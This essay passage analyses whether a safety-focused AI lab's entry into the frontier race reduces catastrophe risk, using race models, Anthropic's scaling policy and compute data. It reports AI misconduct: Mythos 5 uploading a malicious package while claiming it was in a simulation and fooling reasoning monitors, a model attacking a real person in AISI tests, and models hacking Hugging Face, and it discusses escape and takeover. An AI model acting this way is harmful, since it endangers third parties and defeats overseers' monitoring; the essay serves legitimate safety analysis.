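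Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The gap between the two depends on how advanced the AI is. For models that could help amateurs make known chemical or biological weapons, the company expects to meet its own recommendations. For models that could replace its entire research staff, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that the AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own. Anthropic's plan for that stage includes better security, close monitoring of its internal work, and published risk reports with outside review. But the company writes that it can't unilaterally guarantee the safety of AI that advanced. It commits to following its industry recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too.

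The stage at which AI can do the work of a whole lab is close to what this analysis calls the finish, so Anthropic's unconditional promises are weakest where c matters most. Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and the company still promises to delay in some circumstances if it has a significant lead. In a close race, though, its leaders would decide at the time whether to pause.

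Critics saw the change as a broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely share this view, and that some have concluded no lab's safety commitments are worth anything. Many now expect Anthropic to make some effort, but not to do anything that would interfere much with its business plans. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute complained of a "moving goalpost", and the institute's report recommends that Anthropic restore its commitments on pausing.

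Even if Anthropic is right that pausing alone would do little good, the critics could still be right that its retreat narrows the safety gap. If a lab's precautions depend on what its rivals do, it will behave most like them when they are closest behind. A promise to pause regardless would have kept c low in those close races. But the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges to pause. The rivals' risk may therefore have risen along with Anthropic's, so Anthropic's retreat alone doesn't show that the gap has narrowed.

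### If nobody knows how to make the system safe

A lab could keep every promise and still be only slightly safer than its rivals. Part of an incumbent's 30 per cent risk comes from mistakes that a careful lab would avoid, such as skipping a test or ignoring a bad result. The rest comes from failures that nobody knows how to detect or prevent, so care doesn't reduce it.

Suppose 10 of the 30 points of risk are avoidable. A lab that made no avoidable mistakes would then have c = 20 per cent. This equals R0, the risk of the race without that lab, so its joining would not lower the risk. With these numbers, care has to remove more than a third of an incumbent's risk for entry to help. The threshold is g / (L + g), or 0.1 / 0.3, the chance that safety research would have solved the problem before any incumbent finished.

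Anthropic's investigation of its own four incidents suggests that the unavoidable part may be large. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python software is installed, while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic's checks before release had not warned it of misconduct this severe, and when it searched the model's training for a root cause, it found no definitive one. It also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have missed this incident because they too accepted the model's argument that nothing was real.

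AISI's researchers found a related problem when they edited Mythos 5's notes on its earlier work to make it increasingly clear that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise. As the notes became clearer, the model said more often, when asked directly, that an attack would do harm, but it attacked just as often when left to carry on with the task. Even after the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. Training had evidently taught the model to recognise harm when asked about it, but did not reliably stop it from causing harm during a long task.

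Anthropic's care still helped. The company found the fault, published it and released later models that behaved better. In its own reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also has some evidence that additional alignment training reduced the biased reasoning. But a lab can learn from accidents this way only when they are small enough to recover from, and near the end of the race the first serious failure might be catastrophic.

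A model can behave better on average and still pose more risk, because a more capable system can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. Transformer notes that Anthropic called Claude Mythos its best-aligned model to date but also said that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. The company also warned in the model's documentation that its current methods might not prevent catastrophic misalignment in more advanced systems, according to Claw Times. Anthropic calls the problem "unsettled science" and gives this as one reason for supporting a coordinated slowdown in AI development.

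### What doubt about the gap does to the result

None of this evidence settles whether a particular lab would be much safer than its rivals at the end of the race. The simplest way to include that doubt in the model is to suppose that the entrant is either careful, with c = 15 per cent, or no safer than the rest, with c = 30 per cent. The risk after entry increases linearly with c, so we can average the two values, weighted by their probabilities, and put the result into the same formula.

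At even odds, the average c is 22.5 per cent. The risk after entry is then 0.07125 / 0.35, or 20.4 per cent, so joining raises the risk by 0.36 percentage points. The table shows the results for other degrees of confidence, using the earlier average split.

| Chance that the entrant is truly careful | Average c | Winner-identity effect | Aggregate-speed effect | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
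| 100% | 15% | −2.07 | +1.36 | −0.71 |
| 80% | 18% | −1.66 | +1.37 | −0.29 |
| 67% | 20% | −1.38 | +1.38 | 0 |
| 50% | 22.5% | −1.04 | +1.39 | +0.36 |
| 0% | 30% | 0 | +1.43 | +1.43 |

Even someone who thinks the lab is probably careful should expect its entry to raise the risk if they put the chance below two in three. Entry speeds up the race whether or not the lab is careful, but the benefit comes only if it is. A founder who is 80 per cent sure still has a case for joining, but the expected net benefit is well under half what it would be if the founder were certain.

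This calculation assumes that a careful lab and a careless one are equally likely to win, which favours the careful lab because testing takes time. Suppose that thorough testing halves a careful entrant's arrival rate, from 0.05 to 0.025. It would then win 11 per cent of races, compared with 20 per cent for an entrant no more careful than its rivals. If the entrant had a 50 per cent chance of being careful before the race, that chance would fall to 36 per cent once we learned it had won, and joining would raise the expected risk by 0.52 points instead of 0.36. The value of c should therefore be the lab's risk in the races it wins, which are more likely to be the ones in which it hurried.

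## How often the careful lab wins, and whose place it takes

A safer lab lowers the risk only in the races it wins, and the size of the reduction depends on which lab would have won otherwise. In the worked model, the entrant wins one race in five, and each time it replaces an average incumbent whose risk is 30 per cent. Real incumbents differ in how careful they are, and a lab that mostly takes wins from the more careful ones does much less good than one that takes them from the reckless ones.

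### Whose place the entrant takes

Suppose two of the four incumbents are fairly careful, with a risk of 15 per cent if they finished today, and the other two are careless, with a risk of 45 per cent. The average is still 30 per cent. An entrant with c = 15 per cent joins, with the same speed as before. The result depends on which labs lose the wins the entrant takes. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

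| Labs that lose wins to the entrant | Average risk of the winner | Winner-identity effect | Aggregate-speed effect | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the careless ones | 24% | −4.14 | +1.29 | −2.86 |
| All four equally | 27% | −2.07 | +1.36 | −0.71 |
| Only the careful ones | 30% | 0 | +1.43 | +1.43 |

The entrant is the same in every row, but depending on which labs it displaces, it can lower the risk by almost three percentage points or raise it by almost one and a half. When it displaces only labs as careful as itself, the average winner is no safer and the race still ends sooner. To leave the risk unchanged, it has to displace labs whose average risk is 25 per cent, ten points above its own.

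With constant arrival rates, the new lab takes wins from each incumbent in proportion to that incumbent's speed, which gives the middle row. Real competition is probably less even, because a safety-minded lab tends to recruit people who worry about safety, many of whom would otherwise have worked for the more careful incumbents. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. If they had stayed, OpenAI might have been both faster and more careful, so the fair comparison is with an OpenAI that still employed them.

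### What care costs in speed

The entrant in the table halves its risk without losing any speed. In practice, testing and monitoring take staff, computing power and months of work.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses a race model in which care always slows a lab down. Two players race to complete a fixed number of steps, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. Following safety precautions reduces a player's payoff and limits its speed to 1, while a player that ignores them avoids that reduction and moves faster. A careful player therefore always loses to a careless one, however small the difference in speed.

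When the prize is close and worth far more than any income along the way, carelessness can therefore spread even though the group would do better if everyone were careful. If ignoring precautions makes a player one and a half times as fast, the group does best with everyone being careful once the chance of disaster from carelessness exceeds 33 per cent. But carelessness still spreads among players whenever that chance is below 78 per cent.

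Slow labs win more often in the constant-rate race. A lab half as fast as its only rival still wins a third of the time, because it may be lucky. The real race is probably somewhere in between. Luck matters more when labs try different ideas than when they all follow the same recipe and the one with the most chips gets there first.

To add a cost of care to the worked model, let a stand for the entrant's care, from 0 (no more careful than the incumbents) to 1 (perfectly careful). Care removes the same fraction of the entrant's risk and of its speed:

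c = 30% × (1 − a)

l = 0.05 × (1 − a)

| Care (a) | Entrant's risk (c) | Chance of winning | Winner-identity effect | Aggregate-speed effect | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 20% | 0 | +1.43 | +1.43 |
| 1/3 | 20% | 14.3% | −0.98 | +0.98 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 15% | 11.1% | −1.13 | +0.75 | −0.38 |
| 2/3 | 10% | 7.7% | −1.04 | +0.51 | −0.53 |
| 0.9 | 3% | 2.4% | −0.44 | +0.16 | −0.28 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

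Entry lowers risk only when a is above one third, where c falls below R0. The lost speed doesn't change that threshold, but it reduces the benefit above it.

The change in risk can be written as:

Change in risk = l × (c − R0) / (L + l + g)

The denominator hardly changes as the lab becomes more careful, so the reduction is roughly proportional to (1 − a) × (a − 1/3). The first factor is the lab's remaining speed, which falls to zero at a = 1, where the lab is perfectly safe. The second is how far the lab has passed the break-even point. Their product is largest halfway between one third and one, so the benefit peaks near a = 2/3, at about half a percentage point. A lab with the same 10 per cent risk that had lost no speed would lower the risk by 1.43 points, so the slowdown removes almost two thirds of the benefit.

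The peak depends on the assumption that perfect care brings a lab to a halt. If perfect care only halved its speed, more care would always lower the risk further, with the reduction reaching 1.54 points at a = 1. The best argument for a careful lab to grow as large as it can is that money can make up for lost speed. A lab that stayed at a = 2/3 but doubled its arrival rate by spending more would lower the risk by one point instead of half a point, provided its rivals didn't respond.

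Care might also bring in money. In the model used by Cimpeanu and colleagues, customers sometimes find out that a company has ignored safety, and then nobody buys its product. With the paper's costs and sales, and a careless company that is one and a half times as fast as a careful one, the careful company earns 0.6 a round and the careless one 2.4 if customers never find out. If they find out half the time, the careful company earns 1.8 and the careless one 1.2. The extra income doesn't make the careful company faster in the model, but a real lab could spend it on chips.

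Anthropic's sales are consistent with this hopeful story but don't prove it. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at a reported $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026, after growth from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. OpenAI, which had been larger, was at just over $40 billion in August. So Anthropic's precautions up to then had not kept it from overtaking its rival. Perhaps customers valued them, or perhaps they were less demanding than what a lab would have to do at the end of the race.

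### The Saviour's Trap

A lab that wants to reduce risk by winning has a reason to spend less time on the precautions that would make its win worthwhile. Tan describes a related problem, the "Savior's Trap", in which a player that believes itself safer than the others has an extra reason to deploy first (the saviour premium) and so deploys sooner.

In Tan's two-player race, the winner takes the whole prize, but both players suffer the harm if the system is misaligned. When both are equally likely to get alignment right, the harm is the same whether a player leads or follows, so even an enormous harm doesn't affect when they deploy. Each player deploys once the prize, multiplied by the chance that the system is safe, covers the cost of building it.

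For a player that thinks its rival is less safe, the harm does count, and the prize has to be worth only:

Prize needed = (cost of building − harm × difference in safety) / own chance of being safe

With the worked model's risks, the player sees an 85 per cent chance that its own system is safe and a 70 per cent chance that its rival's is. If it thought the rival's system was as safe as its own, it would wait until the prize was worth 1.18 times the cost of building the system. Given the 15-point difference and a catastrophe that costs five times as much as the system, it deploys once the prize is worth 0.29 times the cost of building it. If the catastrophe costs about seven times as much as the system, which is far less than the death of 100 million people would cost, the player deploys even for no prize.

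Both players may each believe they are the safer one and hurry as a result, although at most one of them is right. Tan says that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their speed by the belief that their own lab is safer. xAI has a low safety grade, so at least one lab clearly holds this belief without good reason.

Tan assumes these beliefs rather than explaining how players come to hold them, and the model has only two players. A player also has much less reason to hurry if its rival is still years from deploying.

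In the worked model, the same motive can lead a lab to take less care. Suppose a lab at a = 2/3 is unhappy that it wins only 7.7 per cent of races. If it cuts its care to a = 1/3, it nearly doubles its chance of winning, to 14.3 per cent, and is still ten points safer than the average incumbent. But the average race ends four months sooner, and the whole benefit of the lab's entry disappears. Its leaders might not notice, because they would be winning more often and would still be safer than their rivals.

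### Who is ahead in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI are so close that which one is ahead depends on the test. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model on the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). A week earlier, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) had ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks but judged it bad at software engineering. They called Google's Gemini 4 Neon impressively improved but still overrated.

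The previous generation of models was just as close. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's model was ahead in mathematics and Anthropic's in software engineering.

Leads also don't last. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the same index for about a year from March 2023, but Epoch AI found that no model since has led for much more than three months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.4 in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro passed it 23 days later with 154.7. The uncertainty in each score was several times larger than the gap between the two scores.

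The makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a few months further back. Raschka found that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had reached a level that Anthropic's public models had passed 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

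These comparisons cover only released models, and the labs may have better private ones. They also measure progress towards the finish rather than finishing itself. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

If the entrant won with the labs this close together, its win would replace a win by the runner-up a few months later, so the entrant would have to be only slightly safer than the runner-up to lower risk. But this assumes that the entrant didn't affect the runner-up's date, and the entrant may have spent years bringing that date forward.

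The runner-up would probably also be one of the more careful labs, because the three with the best safety grades, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also lead on capability. xAI, which has one of the lowest grades, was well behind in the spring. In Epoch AI's table, its Grok 4.3 Beta of April 2026 scored below OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025. If Anthropic won, it would therefore most likely take the place of OpenAI or Google, and the safety gap between Anthropic and either of them is small or unclear.

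Computing power is a rougher measure of each lab's chances, but it also covers work the labs haven't released. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five largest American developers were using in December 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Lab | H100 equivalents | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 28% |
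| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 19% |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 10% |

If each lab's chance of winning matched its share of computing power, Anthropic would win 19 per cent of races, close to the 20 per cent in the worked model. Without Anthropic, two thirds of those wins would go to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and only an eighth to SpaceXAI.

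The match with the worked model is a coincidence. The estimates are rough, and Anthropic's figure could be anywhere from 0.84 million to 1.72 million. The five labs don't include the Chinese ones, and the totals include chips used to serve customers, which took up about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025.

### Joining in 2021 and joining now

Nobody could have been confident in 2021 that Anthropic would get this far. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that the company spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. A careful entrant can evidently reach the front within five years, but one success is weak evidence about the odds its founders faced.

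A careful lab's success also doesn't show whether joining was a good idea. In the worked model, a lab that wins a fifth of races and is as fast as each of its rivals lowers risk only if it displaces labs at least ten points more dangerous than itself. The safety grades can't show whether the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is that large.

A careful lab that joined today would need a lower risk of its own to make the race safer, because it would take some of its wins from the careful lab already there. With an earlier entrant at c = 15 per cent among the competitors, the new lab's risk must be below 19.3 per cent instead of 20. A second lab identical to the earlier entrant would lower the overall risk by 0.54 percentage points, compared with 0.71 for the first.

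The newcomer would also need far more money to have the same chance of winning. At the end of 2023, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s, by Epoch AI's estimate. Two years later, SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five labs, had six times as much computing power. Hutcheson (2026) argues in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, based on Anthropic's expansion, that a shortage of money is unlikely to slow the established labs soon. If the newcomer were a tenth as fast as each lab already racing, it would win 2 per cent of races and lower the risk by 0.06 points.

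A careful lab could get close to the leaders for much less than it would cost to lead. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5, and the model scored nearly as high less than six months later. But a lab that always arrives a few months after the leaders doesn't take any wins from them, however careful it is.

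## Whether the first builder settles the outcome

If a lab finishes three months ahead of its rivals, they will build the same thing three months later. In the worked model, the danger is over once the first lab to finish avoids a catastrophe, so what the rivals do afterwards has no effect. In practice OpenAI or Google would carry on, and a careful lab's win would protect people only if it changed what the others did next or reduced the harm their systems could do.

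The variable w is the probability that the first builder's care alone determines whether a catastrophe happens. Every result so far assumes that w is 100 per cent.

### Three assumptions about whose care counts

In the race model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016, all the other teams stop once one succeeds, so only the winner's care affects the danger. Gan instead adds up the danger from every lab's system. A third possibility is that the least careful lab determines the danger for everyone. Economists have long drawn similar distinctions between goods that a whole community shares. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) contrasted goods whose supply is the sum of everyone's contributions with goods that follow a weakest-link rule, under which supply equals the smallest contribution.

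Each assumption suits a different kind of disaster. The winner's care decides the outcome if the first system quickly becomes so powerful that it or its owner can stop anyone else from building another. The risks from each lab add up if every system has its own chance of escaping control, or gives terrorists another set of safeguards to try to break. The overall risk depends on the least careful lab if all the systems share a flaw that shows up only when somebody gives an AI enough freedom.

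The worked model can show how much this matters. We treat the four incumbents as a single rival with their combined arrival rate of 0.2, so that they don't add to one another's danger, and again assume that a safety breakthrough will one day end the danger. Out of every seven races, an entrant with c = 15 per cent finishes first in one, the rival finishes first in four, and the breakthrough comes first in the other two, in which case nothing goes wrong.

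If every system adds danger, the entrant's win carries a 15 per cent risk. If the world survives that, the rival still has a two-in-three chance of finishing before the breakthrough, with a 30 per cent risk if it does. This adds a 20 per cent risk in the cases where the world survives the entrant's system, so the total is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.20, or 32 per cent. If the danger depends only on the least careful lab, the entrant's system fails only in cases where the rival's would fail too. The rival's later arrival then adds two thirds of the 15-point difference between their risks, for a total of 25 per cent.

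| Whose care counts | Risk if the entrant finishes first | Risk if the rival finishes first | Overall risk after entry | Change from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The winner's alone | 15% | 30% | 19.3% | −0.71 |
| Every lab's | 32% | 33.5% | 23.7% | +3.71 |
| The least careful lab's | 25% | 30% | 20.7% | +0.71 |

The entrant's care and speed are the same in every row, but its entry lowers the risk only in the top row. The benefit of having it finish first instead of the rival shrinks from 15 points to 5 if the least careful lab determines the danger, and to 1.5 if the labs' dangers add up.

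Even those smaller benefits come from the delay before the rival finishes. In this model, the rival still needs another five years on average after the entrant wins, and the breakthrough may come within that time. If the rival finished immediately after the entrant, the risk would be the same whichever lab won: 30 per cent under the weakest-link rule, or 40.5 per cent if dangers added up. So when the leading labs are only months apart, almost all of the effect of who wins depends on the winner's care being decisive.

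Nobody knows which row is right, so a fair estimate is an average of them. If w is 80 per cent and the least careful lab determines the danger in the remaining cases, joining lowers the risk by 0.43 points instead of 0.71.

### Why careful labs end up matching reckless ones

In 1942 some physicists working on the atomic bomb feared that an explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on earth. If that had been possible, American caution would not have protected anyone from a reckless German programme. Polborn (2025) starts from this example in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* and works out how labs behave when the least careful one determines the danger.

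Each of N players chooses x, the amount of freedom to give its technology. A higher x means looser restrictions. A catastrophe happens if any player's x reaches a critical level, which nobody knows. The danger therefore depends only on the highest x chosen, and F is the probability that this x reaches the critical level.

If nothing goes wrong, the players compete for a prize, and the technology with more freedom is stronger. The contest formula gives each player's chance:

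Player i's chance of winning = xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α + … + x_N^α)

The exponent α measures how much an advantage in strength counts. If one of two players gives its AI twice as much freedom as the other, it wins two times in three when α is 1, and eight times in nine when α is 3. Everyone gets −1 in a catastrophe. A player that survives gets π if it wins and nothing if it loses, so its expected payoff is:

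(1 − F) × chance of winning × π − F

A lab with tighter restrictions than its most reckless rival can raise its chance of winning by loosening them a little, and this adds no danger because the danger already depends on the rival's higher x. It therefore keeps loosening until the two are level. This is true of any lab that values winning at all, however much it fears a catastrophe, so in every equilibrium where labs don't randomise, they all choose the same x. (In an equilibrium, no lab can do better by changing only its own choice.) Anthropic used a similar argument when it dropped its commitment to pause.

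Once all the players are equally reckless, loosening precautions further increases the danger. The player with the largest π, the one that most wants to win, has the most to gain from doing it anyway. The others will stay at the common level if that player is content to, and will follow if it becomes more reckless. Its preferences alone therefore determine how reckless everyone is, and a careful lab's preferences have no effect.

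A lab that joined out of fear of its rivals could be the one that most wants to win. π is the gain from winning rather than losing, relative to the loss from a catastrophe. Founders who think a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe have a very large π. Their joining could lead every lab to loosen its restrictions, including labs that were reckless for purely commercial reasons.

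Polborn's most surprising result concerns the number of players. A single developer has nobody to outrun and is the safest case. Two competitors are the most dangerous, and further competitors make the best available equilibrium less reckless. For a common level of restrictions to last, the temptation to loosen them must be no greater than the added danger:

(N − 1)/N² × απ / (1 + π/N) ≤ survival elasticity

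The survival elasticity is the percentage fall in the chance of survival when x rises by 1 per cent. If that chance falls from 60 to 58.8 per cent when x rises from 100 to 101, the elasticity is about 2.

The term (N − 1)/N² comes from the contest formula. When all the players are level, raising x by 1 per cent increases a player's chance of winning by about α × (N − 1)/N² percentage points. The fraction is 1/4 with two players, 2/9 with three and 3/16 with four, so a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins when there are more rivals. But a catastrophe is just as bad for a player however many others die with it.

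Polborn works through a case in which the danger rises in proportion to x, for players who think a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good (π = 0.1). The formula gives these probabilities of catastrophe in the best equilibrium:

| Players | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 35.4% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |

When a fifth lab joins four others, the risk falls from 5.2 to 4.5 per cent, even if the newcomer is no more careful than the rest. This benefit of entry would not depend on who wins. But the right-hand column shows that the risk depends much more on how far a small advantage decides the contest. If a small advantage nearly guarantees victory, even players who strongly want to avoid a catastrophe accept a one-in-three chance of causing one.

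The benefit of extra players also holds in general only if π is no more than 1 for the keenest player, and it applies to the best equilibrium. Complete recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium too, because a lab that tightened its restrictions alone would lower its chance of winning without making anyone safer. If α is high enough, this is the only equilibrium. Polborn, like Hirshleifer, thinks players would naturally settle on the best equilibrium. That is more plausible for two governments in regular contact than for five companies that keep secrets.

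In this model, loosening restrictions also takes no resources and doesn't make anyone's system arrive sooner. Polborn later reached the opposite conclusion about the number of firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which accounts for both resources and timing. In that paper, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they shift them towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster. The later model fits a new AI lab better because the lab has to hire from a small pool of researchers and buy scarce chips.

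### How long a careful leader's restraint protects anyone

In Polborn's model, players choose their restrictions once. Real labs can watch one another and revise their choices, so a lab in the lead might slow down hoping that its rival will too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study when slowing down gets the rival to do the same.

Their model has two firms, each of which can develop AI at any speed from zero up to a shared maximum and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant fraction of that maximum. The *safety threshold* is the level of capability that safety research can currently handle. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk never falls as the leader moves further above the threshold. Only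 the leader's level affects the risk, so a follower just behind adds none.

In the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the firm that is behind always develops at full speed. The leader races to a chosen distance (possibly zero) above the threshold, which is the highest capability that safety research can handle, and pauses there until either safety research or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level and at the threshold, both advance only as fast as safety research does. If the leader pauses above the threshold, the risk from its existing system continues until safety research catches up.

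Whether pacing lasts depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh summarise that danger in one number, the *effective hazard*, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make endless racing worth the same to a firm as the actual, changing rate does. They compare it with two cutoffs:

Lower cutoff = (1 − speed of safety research) × (gain from own progress − loss from rival's progress)

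Upper cutoff = (1 − speed of safety research) × gain from own progress

The gain is the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and the loss is the rate at which they shrink as its rival's capability grows. In one example, the gain is 2, the loss is 1 and safety research moves at half the maximum speed, which gives cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Strategies that can last |
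|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Intermediate | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| High | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing |

When the hazard is low, a firm does better by racing forever than by keeping to a safe pace, whatever its rival does. At intermediate levels, both firms would prefer that they both slow down, but neither can bring that about alone. With an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader whose rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races from the start. Slowing down therefore makes sense only if the leader expects its rival to do the same. When the hazard is high, the leader benefits from a short spell at the safe pace even if its rival never slows, so the two firms can't both keep racing forever.

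The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. A lab that also cared about everyone else's losses would be more willing to pace itself, and Fudenberg and Koh note that this makes restraint easier to sustain. This is the best reason in their model for wanting a careful lab in front. But the rival also has to be willing to stop when it catches up, and that depends on its own view of the danger.

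If the leading lab slows down, its restraint protects people only until a rival catches up. After that, the rival's choices determine how dangerous the most advanced system is. Suppose the rival is six months behind and working at full speed. It will catch up in six months if the leader stops completely, or in a year if the leader continues at half speed.

The value of this time depends on how fast safety research progresses. Leads in late 2026 last about three months at best. In the worked model, a three-month delay lowers an incumbent's risk from 30 per cent to 29.3 per cent. With Gan's much faster rate of safety progress, the risk would fall to about 23 per cent. A short lead therefore reduces risk considerably if safety researchers can use advanced systems to learn quickly, but very little otherwise.

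Secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain. Labs use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see each other's progress only after a fixed delay. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed and the delay is six months, a firm that secretly starts racing is three months ahead by the time its rival notices. At a low hazard, pacing fails whatever the delay. At an intermediate hazard, it lasts only if the delay is short enough, and at a high hazard, it can last whatever the delay. But when capabilities are hidden, both firms may also end up racing, however high the hazard.

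Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs, such as the research group METR, could shorten the delay. Their calculation assumes that a hidden system does no harm until its owner releases it. If an unreleased system could escape or sabotage the lab's work, rival labs might learn of the danger only after the disaster had begun.

### What a careful winner can do with its lead

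A careful lab's win lasts only if it stops the next lab from causing the catastrophe it avoided. The careful lab can try to stay ahead permanently, help the rest of the world defend itself, or persuade its rivals to accept limits.

The first builder could stay ahead most easily if AI did most of the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which AI systems improve the software behind AI, and the improved systems then find further improvements. A lead of a few months could grow into one that nobody could close. But the lead grows this way only while the first builder keeps building at full speed. A careful lab's win was supposed to be valuable because the lab would take time for precautions such as testing, but if it stops for six months to test its system, its rivals use those months to catch up.

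A winner can also lose its lead for reasons outside its control. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists espionage, independent discovery and the spread of the technology as ways a winner could fail to keep advanced AI to itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even an AI its designers have successfully aligned may not stay aligned if it has to compete with powerful misaligned systems. A larger lead also gives rivals more to fear, so a winner that tries to keep its lead for good could make the race more hostile. In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) suggests that who controls the development of AGI may matter less than how people handle the fight for control.

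A careful winner could help defenders even if its lead were temporary. Before less careful labs finish, it could find and repair weaknesses in software, design vaccines and watch for misbehaving AI. In the most hopeful case for a careful winner, one lab's system could protect everyone in this way. The most careful lab's efforts would then matter most, whatever the least careful lab did. Hirshleifer called this the best-shot rule.

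But much of the same work also helps attackers. Attackers and defenders can both use an AI that finds flaws in software, for example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* similarly rates biology as strongly favourable to attackers and computer security as moderately so, though it describes its ratings as speculative.

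That essay also objects that a defensive AI has to obey the law, while a hostile one can steal money, break into servers and copy itself freely. The defender does have some advantages, such as public trust and the cooperation of the authorities. The more serious objection is that an attacker needs to win in only one area, if that area is enough for a takeover. If there were five such areas and defenders had a 90 per cent chance of holding each one, independently of the others, they would hold all five only 59 per cent of the time.

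Defences also protect only the people who install them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that optimistic calculations about computer security assume companies will invest in it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* makes the wider point that institutions already take years to understand and respond to a new technology, and may not speed up just because AI does. A three-month lead is enough time to write many software fixes, but probably not to get every hospital and power company to apply them.

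The remaining option is an agreement to slow down, which many people at the leading labs now say they want. In *Racing to Ruin*, a separate model of two competing firms, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). After its models hacked Hugging Face the same month, OpenAI paused its own training, and Altman said the pace of development might have to slow to give society time to adapt, according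 to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

*Racing to Ruin* shows why agreement can fail even when both sides want it. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, neither develops the technology past a definite point. If they learn of a stop too slowly, they can end up racing forever, which makes disaster certain. Disaster is also certain if trust is so low that each firm thinks the other is probably a fanatic that will never stop. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because at middling levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

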